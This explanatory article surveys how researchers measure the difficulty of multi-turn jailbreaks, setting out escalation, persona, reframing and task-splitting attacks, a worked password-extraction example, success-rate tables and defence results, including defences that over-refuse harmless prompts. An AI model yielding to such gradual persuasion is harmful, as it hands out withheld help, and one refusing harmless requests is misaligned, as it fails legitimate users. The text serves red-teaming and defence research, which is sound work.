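# Measuring jailbreak difficulty by turns and strategies in multi-turn social engineering attacks on language models

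## What is a multi-turn social engineering attack on a language model?

A multi-turn social engineering attack on a language model is an attempt to persuade the model, over several messages, to give help that its developers meant it to withhold. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text in reply to text. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with fraud, and a model will usually refuse when a user asks bluntly. Social engineering is an older term for getting something out of people through impersonation, false trust and pressure rather than by breaking in. An attacker may chat with the model first, pretend to be someone else, or ask for a little and then for more. If the model refuses, the attacker may come back with a different story.

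Researchers run these attacks to test how well a model's refusals withstand them. Most report how often the attacks succeed. Some also count the messages and different approaches needed, because they consider a model that complies only after prolonged persuasion safer than one that complies immediately.

### The parts of a test

In a successful attack of this kind, called a *jailbreak*, the attacker gets the model to give help that its safety training or other safeguards are meant to withhold. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes jailbreaks as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

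The model under test is the *target*. The *attacker* writes the messages and can be a person, a fixed script or another language model instructed to pursue the goal. The *judge*, usually also a language model, decides whether the attack has succeeded. A *turn* is one attacker message and the target's reply. The attacker normally has only the access of an ordinary user. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks in a set-up where the attacker cannot inspect the target's internal workings or its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before the conversation.

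*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested attacks in which one model wrote the messages and another scored the target's replies against written criteria. The attacker had at most ten turns and could delete a failed exchange and try again up to ten times. The researchers ran twenty attacks for each combination of target model and harmful goal. The scoring model's judgments of what counted as a successful jailbreak did not always match the researchers', so they carried out the attacks by hand for the five conversations they wanted to study closely.

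Each harmful goal in a test set is called a *behaviour*. HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) is a collection of behaviours, and Zhang and colleagues use 159 of them, the same subset as earlier work on multi-turn attacks. AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al., 2024) consists of 110 harmful tasks for agents, which are models that can use tools such as a browser or an email account and carry out a job in several steps.

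The usual result of a test is the *attack success rate*, or ASR:

ASR = behaviours jailbroken within the budget ÷ behaviours tested

The budget is the maximum number of turns, retries and fresh starts the attacker may use. Definitions of attack success rate (ASR) vary. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Foot-In-The-Door*, define it as the percentage of attempts that succeed, and they make three attempts at each request. If exactly one of the three attempts succeeded for every request, the ASR would be 33% counted by attempt but 100% counted by request.

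### What a conversation changes

In a single-prompt attack everything the attacker has to say stands in one message, and so does everything a safeguard could notice. In a conversation the reply depends on more than the latest message. Zhang and colleagues write it like this:

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t-1})

Here M is the target model, q_t is the attacker's message at turn t, r_t is the reply, and H_{t-1} is the history of all earlier messages and replies. The model stays the same from turn to turn. Its answers change because a chat program sends it the whole conversation again with each new message, so the text it receives keeps growing.

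The attacker can therefore leave out of any message what the history already supplies, and can spread the harmful aim over messages that each look innocent. The target also wrote half of that history. In at least some methods, the attacker reads the target's previous reply, r_{t-1}, before choosing the next message, q_t. Zhang and colleagues classify Crescendo, a method of gradual escalation, as composing its messages during the conversation, and Weng and colleagues' method as drafting a sequence of requests in advance and adjusting it when the target refuses.

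The judge can score the latest reply alone or the whole conversation history, which matters when the answer is spread across several replies. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, count an attack as successful at the first turn where the judge's score reaches a set threshold, and as failed if no turn within the budget reaches it.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, call an interaction multi-turn only if the model's behaviour at one turn depends on earlier turns and can affect later ones. This rules out a batch of separate prompts that share a topic. They also distinguish tests that replay a fixed transcript, in which the model's replies cannot change what comes next.

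### The main patterns of attack

Crescendo is the best-known case of gradual escalation. The attacker opens with a harmless general question related to the goal, then builds each request on something the target has just written, so the attacker's own messages barely mention the goal. If the target refuses, the attacker edits the message and sends it again. Russinovich and colleagues think the attack works because language models tend to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves.

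Weng and colleagues base their attack on the foot-in-the-door effect, which the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated in 1966. Participants who had first put up a small sign in favour of safe driving were much more likely to accept a large, ugly one later. The attack uses a sequence of requests, twelve in their main experiments, each slightly worse than the one before. After a refusal, the attacker deletes the refused message, then either inserts an intermediate request or presses the target model to revise its previous answer to match what the request asked for.

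Psychologists use self-perception theory to explain why people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. According to the theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, so someone who has agreed once comes to see themselves as cooperative. *Foot In The Door* (2024) applies this explanation to language models, though the effect probably doesn't require a model to have anything like attitudes. Russinovich and colleagues also liken Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door effect, but their explanation is only that agreeable text in the history makes more of it likely. Under either explanation, early concessions lead to later ones, so a high success rate can't show which is right. Escalation can also happen without anyone planning it. *D-Judge* (2026), a paper on defences, points out that an attack guided by a judge's harmfulness scores tends to escalate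 gradually anyway.

Attacks that use a persona borrow more openly from persuasion. The attacker might claim to be an auditor or a colleague in trouble. Singh, Abri and Namin (2023), in *Exploiting Large Language Models (LLMs) through Deception Techniques and Persuasion Principles*, made an early attempt to use con artists' techniques on chatbots. They took six principles from research on human persuasion (reciprocation, consistency, social proof, likeability, authority and scarcity) and wrote scenarios for GPT-4, Llama 2, Claude and Bard. In one, the attacker posed as a software developer trying to rescue a client's computer. They concluded that the models were vulnerable to social engineering, but their scoring was generous. For a scenario about market manipulation, they recorded a success against every model except Claude. Yet GPT-4's reply called such manipulation fraud and then named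 broad types of it, such as accounting irregularities, so another judge might well not have counted it as a jailbreak.

A second study from the same year, *The Earth is Flat because* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), had a tighter design and a harmless subject. It asked five models factual questions, kept those that each model answered correctly, and then argued for a wrong answer over at most four turns. The first message simply asserted the wrong answer, and later messages repeated it or added an appeal to logic, credentials or emotion. After every turn the researchers asked the original question again. They left this check out of the conversation history because a model often agreed politely without changing its answer. The conversation stopped at the first wrong answer. By the fourth turn, GPT-4 had changed its answer on 20.7% of the questions and the smallest Llama 2 chat model on 78.2%.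 The study did not test jailbreaking, since it requested nothing forbidden, but checking after each turn and stopping at the first success yields a turn count as well as a success rate. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) keeps the hidden check and combines each of four kinds of appeal with each of seven persuasion strategies.

Reframing a request after a refusal most resembles a human confidence trick. The attacker drops the failed argument and presents the request as something different. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), an attacker model impersonates people its victim trusts and, for example, shifts from urgency to emotional pressure when the victim refuses. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a harmless example in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 accepts that the Earth is flat after the conversation turns from the facts to trust between the speakers.

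An attacker can split a forbidden task into questions that are each innocent on their own, then assemble the answers, sometimes from separate conversations. This method doesn't draw on social psychology and would work on a reference librarian who felt no pressure. Other methods come from computer science. *THRD* (2026) describes Tempest as exploring many branches of a conversation at once and tracking small concessions, and RACE as recasting a harmful question as a reasoning exercise.

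Real attacks mix these patterns. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues sort 45 published methods and allow several labels for each, but their two reviewers still disagreed at first on five of them.

### A password in five turns

Suppose the operator of a museum chatbot gives it a password, "heron", and tells it that visitors on a treasure hunt must find the word themselves. A visitor says she is leading a school party and asks how the hunt works. The chatbot explains that the password is an animal in the river gallery. She asks whether to take the children to the birds or the fish, and it sends her to the birds. At the third turn she asks for the word itself, and the chatbot refuses. She agrees that it was right to refuse, and asks what the children should look for. It describes long legs, a grey back and a habit of standing still in shallow water. Finally, she asks for help with a worksheet that has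 a blank for the bird it has just described, and the chatbot fills in "heron".

Only the third of the visitor's five messages states her aim of getting the word, and it failed. Three of the others are questions any teacher might ask, and the last would be useless at the start of a new conversation because it refers back to an earlier description. A filter that reads messages one at a time would therefore catch the message that did no harm. The chatbot's own replies supplied most of what the visitor needed. The attack also combined nearly every pattern: a role, small concessions, a change of subject after the refusal, and a task split into pieces. If the visitor could have deleted the third exchange, she would have used five turns while the chatbot's context would have contained only four, so the count would depend on whose turns are counted.

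Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, ran a real version of this game on 363 models. They gave each model a random 16-character code and instructed it never to reveal the code. An AI agent directed by a researcher extracted the code from 296 of them, mostly with a single message. One model leaked its code over five turns, in which the agent got it to agree to a series of small things and then asked for the code. The paper prints only part of the model's last reply, and that part is a refusal, so the code must have appeared later in the reply. Other models also quoted the code while refusing to reveal it. The researchers checked for leaks with a plain text match, which catches these cases, whereas a judge that looked for refusals would have missed them.

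Zoppi Serpa and colleagues do not call a leaked code a jailbreak, because the code is harmless and no safety policy forbids revealing it. The museum example likewise resembles a jailbreak, but nothing harmful is at stake. A password-guarding game also doesn't have to involve a conversation. In the version of the game Gandalf that *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) uses, the attacker gets one message and one reply and must then guess the word, so the attacker could not use the museum visitor's method.

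### Neighbouring subjects

Research on language models that deceive people also uses the term "social engineering". To study how scams unfold, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, simulated 18,648 dialogues in which one model played a scammer and another stood in for a human victim. They excluded OpenAI's GPT models because these refused at the first turn to write a scammer's lines, whereas a jailbreak study sets out to measure such refusals.

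He et al. study a closer case, in which the target is an agent that handles a user's money and data. The attacker succeeds by getting the agent to make a payment or give away private information. The methods are those of a multi-turn jailbreak, but the harm comes from an action the agent takes, whereas a jailbreak usually produces text.

Prompt injection means placing instructions where a model will wrongly treat them as orders to follow. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in a web page, email or document that the model later reads, and need never talk to the model. Usage of the term is unsettled, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues class jailbreaking as one kind of prompt injection. Tests by He and colleagues give a practical reason to distinguish persuasion from injected commands. When the attacker added command text to its persuasion on their Chinese tasks, the success rate rose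 from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6.

A many-shot jailbreak is a single-turn attack, though it can be as long as a conversation. The attacker fills one prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, more than a hundred according to Russinovich and colleagues, and puts the real request at the end. The target writes nothing until it has received the whole prompt, so the attacker has no replies to build on and no refusal to recover from. *SoK* excludes single prompts that contain invented dialogues, and it requires an attack within one conversation to include at least two attacker messages with real replies.

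## Why measure an attacker's effort as well as the success rate?

An attack success rate depends on the model and on how many messages and fresh starts the attacker is allowed. Raising either limit usually raises the rate for the same model. When the limits are high enough, nearly every attack succeeds, and the rate can no longer be used to tell models apart. The effort each success took may still differ between them.

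*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) recorded both success and effort for an automated attacker made up of several language models. One model drafts strategies for a behaviour (the paper calls them plans), each with a persona, a setting, an approach and an outline of the conversation. Another conducts the conversation. A judge scores every reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a jailbreak. If the score drops from one turn to the next, another component rewrites the message and tries again. In the standard set-up, the attacker had ten strategies per behaviour, seven turns per strategy and up to four rewrites per message.

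They then varied this budget against a single target, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training against multi-turn attacks. With ten strategies and no rewriting, the success rate was 19.5% when the attacker had two turns and 92.7% when it had eight. With seven turns, it was 70.7% for ten strategies and 97.6% for forty. The success rate reported for this model could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to 98%, depending on the attacker's budget. The rate was lower at ten turns (87.8%) than at eight, and the researchers suspect that long conversations confuse both attacker and target. But their percentages all fit a test set of 41 behaviours, in which case the drop would be only two behaviours and could easily be chance.

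Success rates near 100% are not new either. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, the British government's AI testing institute got harmful answers from four models in 90% to 100% of cases by repeating the same attack patterns five times. Success rates therefore separate these models by at most ten percentage points. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) object that a yes-or-no success rate ignores the resources an attack uses, when real attackers and testers have limited time, computing power and money. They limit the number of strategies and the number of turns in each, and propose a score, Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, for comparing models whose final success rates are similar.

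### Turns and strategies in X-Teaming

The table gives the X-Teaming results on HarmBench. The three effort columns are averages over successful attacks.

| Target | Success rate | Strategies | Turns | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.1% | 1.34 | 4.00 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 96.2% | 4.51 | 4.95 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 1.61 | 4.31 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, extra training | 91.8% | 2.43 | 4.32 | 0.71 |
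| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.4% | 2.20 | 3.96 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.5% | 2.71 | 4.55 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.9% | 2.14 | 4.52 | 1.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet* | 67.9% | 11.0 | 3.39 | 0.24 |

*Larger budget: 50 strategies, ten turns and five rewrites.

Attack success rates against DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by only two percentage points, but the attacker usually broke DeepSeek with its first or second strategy and needed four or five for Claude. This is the best argument for measuring effort, because the two models look equally weak on success rate alone, even though the number of strategies needed differs by a factor of more than three.

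The turn counts are much less informative. They range only from 3.39 to 4.95, and the lowest belongs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though it had the lowest attack success rate and took by far the most strategies to jailbreak. Eleven strategies take at least eleven turns, so an average of 3.39 can only describe the conversation that finally worked. If each of the ten conversations before it ran to the ten-turn limit, the attacker used about a hundred turns failing and then three or four succeeding. A strategy that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was hard to find but took few turns. Rahman and colleagues write that Claude 3.7 Sonnet required the most resources, which is true of turns but not of strategies.

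These averages leave out every behaviour on which the attack failed, so a model that completely resists the difficult requests gets no credit for it. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on all the cybercrime behaviours but on only 41.2% of those in the harmful content category, so the model's average overrepresents the subjects it defended worst.

The other problem is that the attacker had a larger budget for the Claude models than for the others, where it stopped after ten strategies. Successes against Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 11.0 strategies on average, so at least some of them came after that limit. The difference in budget hardly matters for DeepSeek V3, because ten strategies were enough to break it on almost every behaviour. It matters more for Llama 3 70B, which the attacker had still not broken on 15% of behaviours after ten strategies. In a smaller trial, the larger budget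 brought the success rate close to 100% on all the models outside the Claude family. Some of those extra successes presumably came late and would have raised the average number of strategies.

### Effort in older computer security

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed measuring security by the attacker's effort. Official ratings at the time graded the safeguards built into a system during its design. A higher grade might well have meant a safer system, but nobody could use it to predict how well the system would withstand an actual attack.

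Reliability engineers had a better kind of measure, such as the mean time until a machine fails. Littlewood and colleagues wanted a similar measure for security, but found that time was the wrong scale, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They used effort instead, so they could express a system's security as the mean effort to the next breach, or as the probability that it resists an attack of a given effort.

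Jailbreak researchers now use rough versions of two measures: the mean effort needed to breach a model, and the probability that the model resists an attack with a given budget. They try to estimate the first with the average number of strategies per success. The second is 1 − ASR, where ASR is the attack success rate at that budget. The measures are compatible because each success rate is one point on the curve of success rate against effort.

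The difficulty in measuring effort is choosing a unit. Littlewood and colleagues thought of effort as a mixture of money, elapsed time, experience and ability, and they included preparation, such as practising on another system. Some effort can't be measured by counting attempts. For example, a larger bribe is more likely to work than a smaller one, but the difference is in the amount of money, not the number of attempts. Two of the group joined Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, to run two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and reward in practice.

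Littlewood and colleagues also point out that people already judged ciphers informally by comparing the effort needed to read the data with its value to the attacker. Measuring effort is useful for jailbreaks for the same reason, even though a model that breaks after seven hours is still broken. An attacker who values the answer enough will spend the seven hours, but someone who wants a rude poem will give up much sooner.

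### Choosing a unit

A researcher can count turns and strategies from a transcript, whether a person or a program wrote the messages. But these counts leave out much of the attacker's work. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran the foot-in-the-door attack with eight planned turns but allowed up to 35 queries in each attempt, to cover refusals and rewording. A query is any message sent to the target, including one the attacker later deletes. The 35 queries would matter to an operator who limits how many messages a user can send.

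Tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, are closer to what an automated attack costs to run, but a higher token count doesn't always mean a harder target. In the X-Teaming experiments, a successful attack averaged 4,357 tokens against DeepSeek V3 and 3,052 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because DeepSeek writes longer replies.

The choice of unit can also change which attack looks more efficient. In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) compared their attack of the same name with an earlier one, GALA, on targets that had an added safety prompt. ATTCK-R achieved 0.494 jailbreaks per hour of running time and GALA 0.461, or roughly one every two hours for each. But ATTCK-R used about 53,200 tokens per conversation to GALA's 32,000, and it also cost more per success. About two thirds of its tokens went on planning its next message and updating its notes on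 the conversation, which the target never sees. Those tokens reflect how much the attacker thinks, and only indirectly how well the target resists. Running time, as the researchers acknowledge, depends on the hardware and on how fast a company's servers respond, so it can rank attacks within one experiment but not between laboratories.

Measuring effort in dollars would combine tokens, computer time and wages in one figure, but prices change so quickly that one year's cost is a poor guide to the next year's.

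The natural unit of effort for human attackers is hours of expert work, including time spent reading replies and thinking up new approaches. The UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so it cannot rank them by whether they can be broken, but it can rank them by expert effort. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that, for certain types of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, explains that the testers timed the search for a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, and that the time rose from minutes to several hours.

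In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) gives an increase from ten minutes to seven hours, a factor of 42, presumably for the same comparison. Davies, who works at the institute, also shows that the time depends heavily on the request. Jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, because companies have concentrated their defences on a few subjects. The time also varies by provider. Davies says the team needed around 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and around five hours for others. Capability scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models (R² = 0.097).

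The 40-fold figure describes two models and a few kinds of request, so it doesn't show how quickly AI models in general are becoming safer. It also depends on the testers' experience. An hour of work by a team that has spent two years breaking models is not equivalent to an hour by a beginner, or by the same team a year earlier. The seven hours are also the time it took to find a universal jailbreak, and using one that somebody else has found may take minutes. Littlewood and colleagues noticed the same pattern in Trojan horses, where nearly all the effort goes into planting the hidden program and setting it off is trivial.

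Expert hours may also matter less as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A hundred more turns would take a person an afternoon but can be automated with little effort. A turn count therefore needs a note of whether a person or a program took the turns.

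### Cost per success

Miah and colleagues deal with the missing failures by charging for them. They define the cost of a jailbreak as

cost per success = mean effort per behaviour ÷ ASR

The mean effort covers every behaviour in the test, and a failed attack counts for all the effort the attacker spent before the budget ran out. Dividing the mean by the success rate gives total effort divided by total successes, because the number of behaviours cancels. Miah and colleagues compare this ratio to the expected number of guesses needed to find a password.

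The Defense Robustness Index is the attacker's effort per success with a defence divided by the effort per success without it. Suppose attacks on an undefended model take 6 turns on average and succeed 60% of the time. Over 100 behaviours, the attacker uses 600 turns to get 60 successes, or 10 turns per success. With a defence, attacks average 9 turns and succeed 15% of the time, so the attacker uses 900 turns to get 15 successes, or 60 turns per success. The index is 60 ÷ 10 = 6.

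The same 6 is also 1.5 × 4, because each attack takes 1.5 times as many turns and a quarter as many attacks succeed. Any value of the index is the product of a factor for effort and a factor for the success rate.

Counting the strategies used in failed attacks widens the gap between the two Claude models in the X-Teaming experiments, which were attacked with the same budget. Successful attacks took an average of 11.0 strategies against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.51 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 2.4. If every failed attack used all 50 strategies, the means over all behaviours are 23.5 and 6.2 respectively. Dividing these means by the success rates gives about 35 and 6.5 strategies per success, a ratio of more than five.

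This measure of effort fits an attacker who has a list of goals, gives up on each when the budget runs out and doesn't much mind which ones succeed. The effort is different for an attacker who wants one particular thing, and may be two turns or more than anyone has tried.

### What TRACE found for real defences

TRACE is a defence for which Miah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a private assessment before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, argues for an innocent reading and for a hostile one, gives a risk score, and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline. They tested it on 120 behaviours with seven multi-turn attacks, and measured effort in a unit suited to each attack. The last two columns below split the index as in the example above, and are calculated from the published figures.

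| Attack | Unit of effort | ASR undefended | ASR with TRACE | Index | Part from success rate | Part from effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | turns | 90.8% | 20.8% | 6.4 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Crescendo | turns | 74.2% | 14.2% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| ActorAttack | attempts | 45.0% | 4.2% | 11.9 | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | iterations | 98.3% | 21.7% | 11.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| ICON | reformulations | 86.7% | 1.7% | 121.9 | 52 | 2.3 |
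| Foot-in-the-door | attempts | 80.8% | 20.0% | 6.5 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| AMA | iterations | 48.3% | 19.2% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

TRACE made every attack harder, by a factor of between 3 and 122. But most of that increase comes from lower success rates, which the researchers had already reported. The change in effort contributes a factor of at most about 2.5. For Crescendo that factor is 1.0, so the index adds no information beyond the two success rates.

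The short budgets are partly responsible. The foot-in-the-door attack and ActorAttack had at most three attempts at each behaviour, so the average had to lie between one and three, however resistant the model was. In a separate test with single-message attacks, the attacker had ten attempts, and TRACE raised the average number used from 3.5 to 8.0. The success rate against the defended model was 11.7% after three attempts, 21.7% after five and 38.3% after ten, so a limit of three would have missed most of the successes. The remaining behaviours would have taken more than ten attempts, but how many more is unknown.

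The 122 deserves particular caution, because the index becomes very large and very unreliable when a defence is nearly perfect. A success rate of 1.7% on 120 behaviours means two successes. An earlier version of the same defence, halfway through its training, allowed three, and its index was 82.9. With a single success the index would have been around 240, and with none the formula would divide by zero.

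Comparing defences against the same attack is safer, because the unit and the limits are then the same. Miah and colleagues tested six other defences. Llama Guard, a separate model that checks replies for unsafe content, had an index of 1.0 against X-Teaming and Chain-of-Attacks, meaning it made no measurable difference, but 4.8 against foot-in-the-door. NBF, a filter that tries to predict when a conversation is heading somewhere unsafe, scored 31.3 against ICON but no more than 1.2 against X-Teaming, Chain-of-Attacks and foot-in-the-door. STAIR, which also trains the model to reason before it answers, did better than TRACE on Crescendo (8.1 to 5.2) and worse on the other six attacks. A defence can therefore multiply the effort one attack takes by thirty and leave another about as easy as before, and a sensible attacker will use the easier one.

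A model that refuses everything gets a perfect result on effort measures, as it does on success rates. STAIR fully answered only 44.1% of a set of harmless prompts on sensitive-sounding subjects, compared with 93.2% for the undefended model and 93.0% for TRACE. Miah and colleagues also trained a variant of TRACE with a simpler reward and without the examples of sensitive but harmless requests. X-Teaming succeeded against this variant on 0.8% of behaviours, compared with 20.8% for the full version, but the variant refused 36.7% of the harmless prompts, up from 7.0%.

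## What counts as one turn and one strategy?

Attackers reword messages, delete refusals from the history and abandon conversations, and researchers disagree about which of those exchanges count as turns. Strategies are harder to count than turns, because two plans with different characters and settings can depend on the same trick.

### One log and six turn counts

Suppose another visitor wants the museum chatbot's password. In her first conversation, she sends three messages. The chatbot refuses the third, and she gives up. She then opens a new conversation with a different story. The chatbot answers her first message but refuses her second, so she deletes the refused exchange and sends a reworded message. The chatbot answers it. Its reply to her next message includes the password, but she misses it in the middle of the long text. She asks again, and the chatbot refuses.

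The new version was a *retry*, the deletion was a *backtrack* and the new conversation was a *restart*. She sent eight messages, but the number of turns depends on whether we include the abandoned conversation and the deleted exchange, and whether we stop counting at the password or at the last message.

| Conversations counted | Deleted exchange counted? | Turns up to the password | Turns up to the last message |
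|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | 7 | 8 |
| Both | No | 6 | 7 |
| Second only | Yes | 4 | 5 |
| Second only | No | 3 | 4 |

These rules give every count from three to eight, and the best choice depends on the purpose. Seven measures the visitor's effort, since she had to send that many messages to get the password. Someone studying how context weakens a refusal may prefer three, which measures how much conversation the chatbot had received when it revealed the password. A researcher with the full log can report both.

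Zhang and colleagues avoid some of the ambiguity by setting separate limits on turns and interactions. An interaction is any exchange with the target, including a retry, so the visitor's second conversation had four turns and five interactions. In STING, Talokar and colleagues' automated attack on agents, a retry uses another turn and the refusal stays in the history.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, instead count only the messages still in a conversation when it ends, and average the count over successes and failures alike. The visitor's two conversations would have three and four turns, for an average of 3.5. The researchers trained an attacker model that decides when to stop and compared it with a dozen other attacks. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, SEMA-Auto and an older attack called Chain of Attack both averaged 2.7 turns. The researchers point out that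 this tie is misleading because the count leaves out messages that Chain of Attack sent and later deleted.

Including failed conversations also changes the average number of turns. SEMA-Auto's successful conversations had a median of two turns, but its failed ones averaged 5.5 turns on AdvBench and 7.6 on HarmBench. An average over all conversations therefore rises when more attacks fail, while an average over only successes, such as X-Teaming's, may not.

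Data from human attackers can also leave out messages from failed attempts. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, published 537 jailbreaks by professional testers, containing 2,912 messages, or 5.4 per jailbreak. The set includes only successful conversations. Some behaviours went to a second or third tester after an earlier one failed, and the average excludes the earlier testers' messages.

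A deleted exchange can still help the attacker. According to *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026), Crescendo removes refusals from the target's history without giving the attacker model the reason the message failed. The attack in that paper also removes the refused exchange, but it keeps a short record for the attacker of what has been tried, why the target refused and what remains to try. This record accounts for most of the attack's improvement, so a measure of effort should include the deleted exchange.

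### First success or last reply?

A judge that reads only the last reply would count the museum visitor's attack as a failure, because the model refused her final message. To measure how often this happens, Feng and colleagues collected conversations from several attacks on five models and had two judges score each reply separately. They called a jailbreak lost if a judge counted an earlier reply as a success but not the last one. The table gives lost jailbreaks as a share of the conversations that contained a success, and each range covers the two judges' results.

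| Attack | What normally ends the conversation | Lost on AdvBench | Lost on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | The plan runs out | 37.0–37.5% | 26.5–28.8% |
| SEMA | A fixed plan runs out | 10.9–16.3% | 20.3–30.8% |
| Crescendo | A judge inside the attack accepts a reply | 6.0–7.6% | 6.1–10.7% |
| X-Teaming | A judge inside the attack accepts a reply | 5.4–8.0% | 9.5–11.8% |
| SEMA-Auto | The attacker decides to stop | 3.7–5.1% | 7.8–13.4% |

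Foot-in-the-door and SEMA lose the most because neither checks whether the target has already complied. Both continue as planned, and the target may refuse the next request or answer it harmlessly.

Counting success on any reply, instead of only the last, can raise the success rate a lot. Against the small model Qwen2.5-3B, foot-in-the-door succeeded on 17.3% of AdvBench requests when only the last reply counted and 41.5% when any of the first ten did. The gap is wider for GOAT, an automated attack that has no judge and always uses its full ten turns. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 5.0% of HarmBench behaviours when only the last reply counted and 66.7% when any reply did.

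Feng and colleagues nevertheless defend scoring the last reply in their main results. They argue that if any reply can count, a ten-turn attack gets ten chances, and an attacker with no turn limit could continue until one succeeded by luck. They would compare a ten-turn attack scored this way with ten separate single-message attempts. Scoring only the last reply gives each attack one chance and rewards attackers that can tell when they have succeeded.

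This objection is fair when comparing a ten-turn success rate with a one-message rate. It is weaker against a turn count that records the first success, because an attack that needs nine turns is recorded as needing nine. The last reply is only where the attacker happened to stop. If a model gives harmful instructions at the fourth turn and refuses at the fifth, the user still has the instructions. Feng and colleagues accept this, so they report the any-reply rate separately.

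The first success needs checking, because a judge that scores ten replies has ten chances to accept one by mistake. When Feng and colleagues reran each attack's own judge on replies it had accepted, Crescendo's judge accepted 82.8% of them again and X-Teaming's accepted 92.0%. A false acceptance records a jailbreak too early, or records one that never happened. A second judge should confirm the reply before its position becomes the result. If the second judge rejects it, the search should continue through the later replies.

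The rule also has to define success when the harmful result comes in parts. STING divides each task into steps and counts a jailbreak only when the agent has completed them all, so an agent that completes only the first two of three harmful steps does not count as jailbroken. X-Teaming defines success differently, so Talokar and colleagues decline to compare the two attacks' success rates.

### Plans, tactics and families

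Researchers use the word "strategy" at very different levels of generality. In X-Teaming and STING, it means an individual plan for one behaviour. Human testers may instead label their tactics, as in the study by Li, Han and colleagues, where testers filed each successful jailbreak under one tactic, such as obfuscation or hiding the real aim over several messages. A strategy family is a broader type, such as gradual escalation, which includes both Crescendo and foot-in-the-door.

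Zhang and colleagues treat all of Crescendo as one fixed strategy but each X-Teaming plan as a separate strategy. A model that resists ten plans may therefore have resisted ten versions of one approach, which is much weaker evidence of robustness than resisting ten different approaches.

Plans from one generator are especially likely to overlap. STING asks a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, for ten distinct plans at once, and tells it to vary the persona, setting, approach and course of the conversation. For the museum chatbot, the model might propose a teacher with a worksheet, a grandfather with a crossword and a journalist with an unfinished caption. All three would get the chatbot to describe the animal and then fill in a blank. If the museum stopped its chatbot from filling in blanks that reveal the password, all three plans would fail.

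Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that different plans lead to similar conversations. They scored how similar in meaning the attack messages at the same turn were across runs, with higher scores for more similar messages. X-Teaming followed a new plan in each run, while Crescendo repeated its one strategy. Against Llama 3 70B, X-Teaming's opening messages were slightly more varied (0.756, compared with 0.784 for Crescendo), but both attacks averaged 0.784 over all turns. Against GPT-4o, the averages were also close, at 0.809 for X-Teaming and 0.815 for Crescendo.

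Some of this similarity is unavoidable because all the messages for a behaviour pursue the same goal. A threat and a plea for the same password, for example, would share much of their meaning. We therefore can't conclude from the scores that the plans used the same trick, but by this measure a new persona and outline produced little more variety than running one strategy again. In the same study, repeated runs of Crescendo's strategy eventually broke about as many behaviours as X-Teaming's named plans.

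As a practical test, two plans are versions of one strategy if the same change to the target model would stop both. Researchers can seldom make the change and test it, so they have to judge from the plans and transcripts, and some cases are hard to decide.

An attacker's persona can change midway. STING's attacker must keep the same voice throughout, but may drop details of the persona if the target stalls near the end. The steps of the plan stay the same, so this is still one strategy. But if the museum visitor stops being a teacher who needs a worksheet and becomes a technician who must test the password, she gives the chatbot a new reason to comply and takes a new route to the answer. That is a second strategy, which counting conversations would miss because she never opened a new one.

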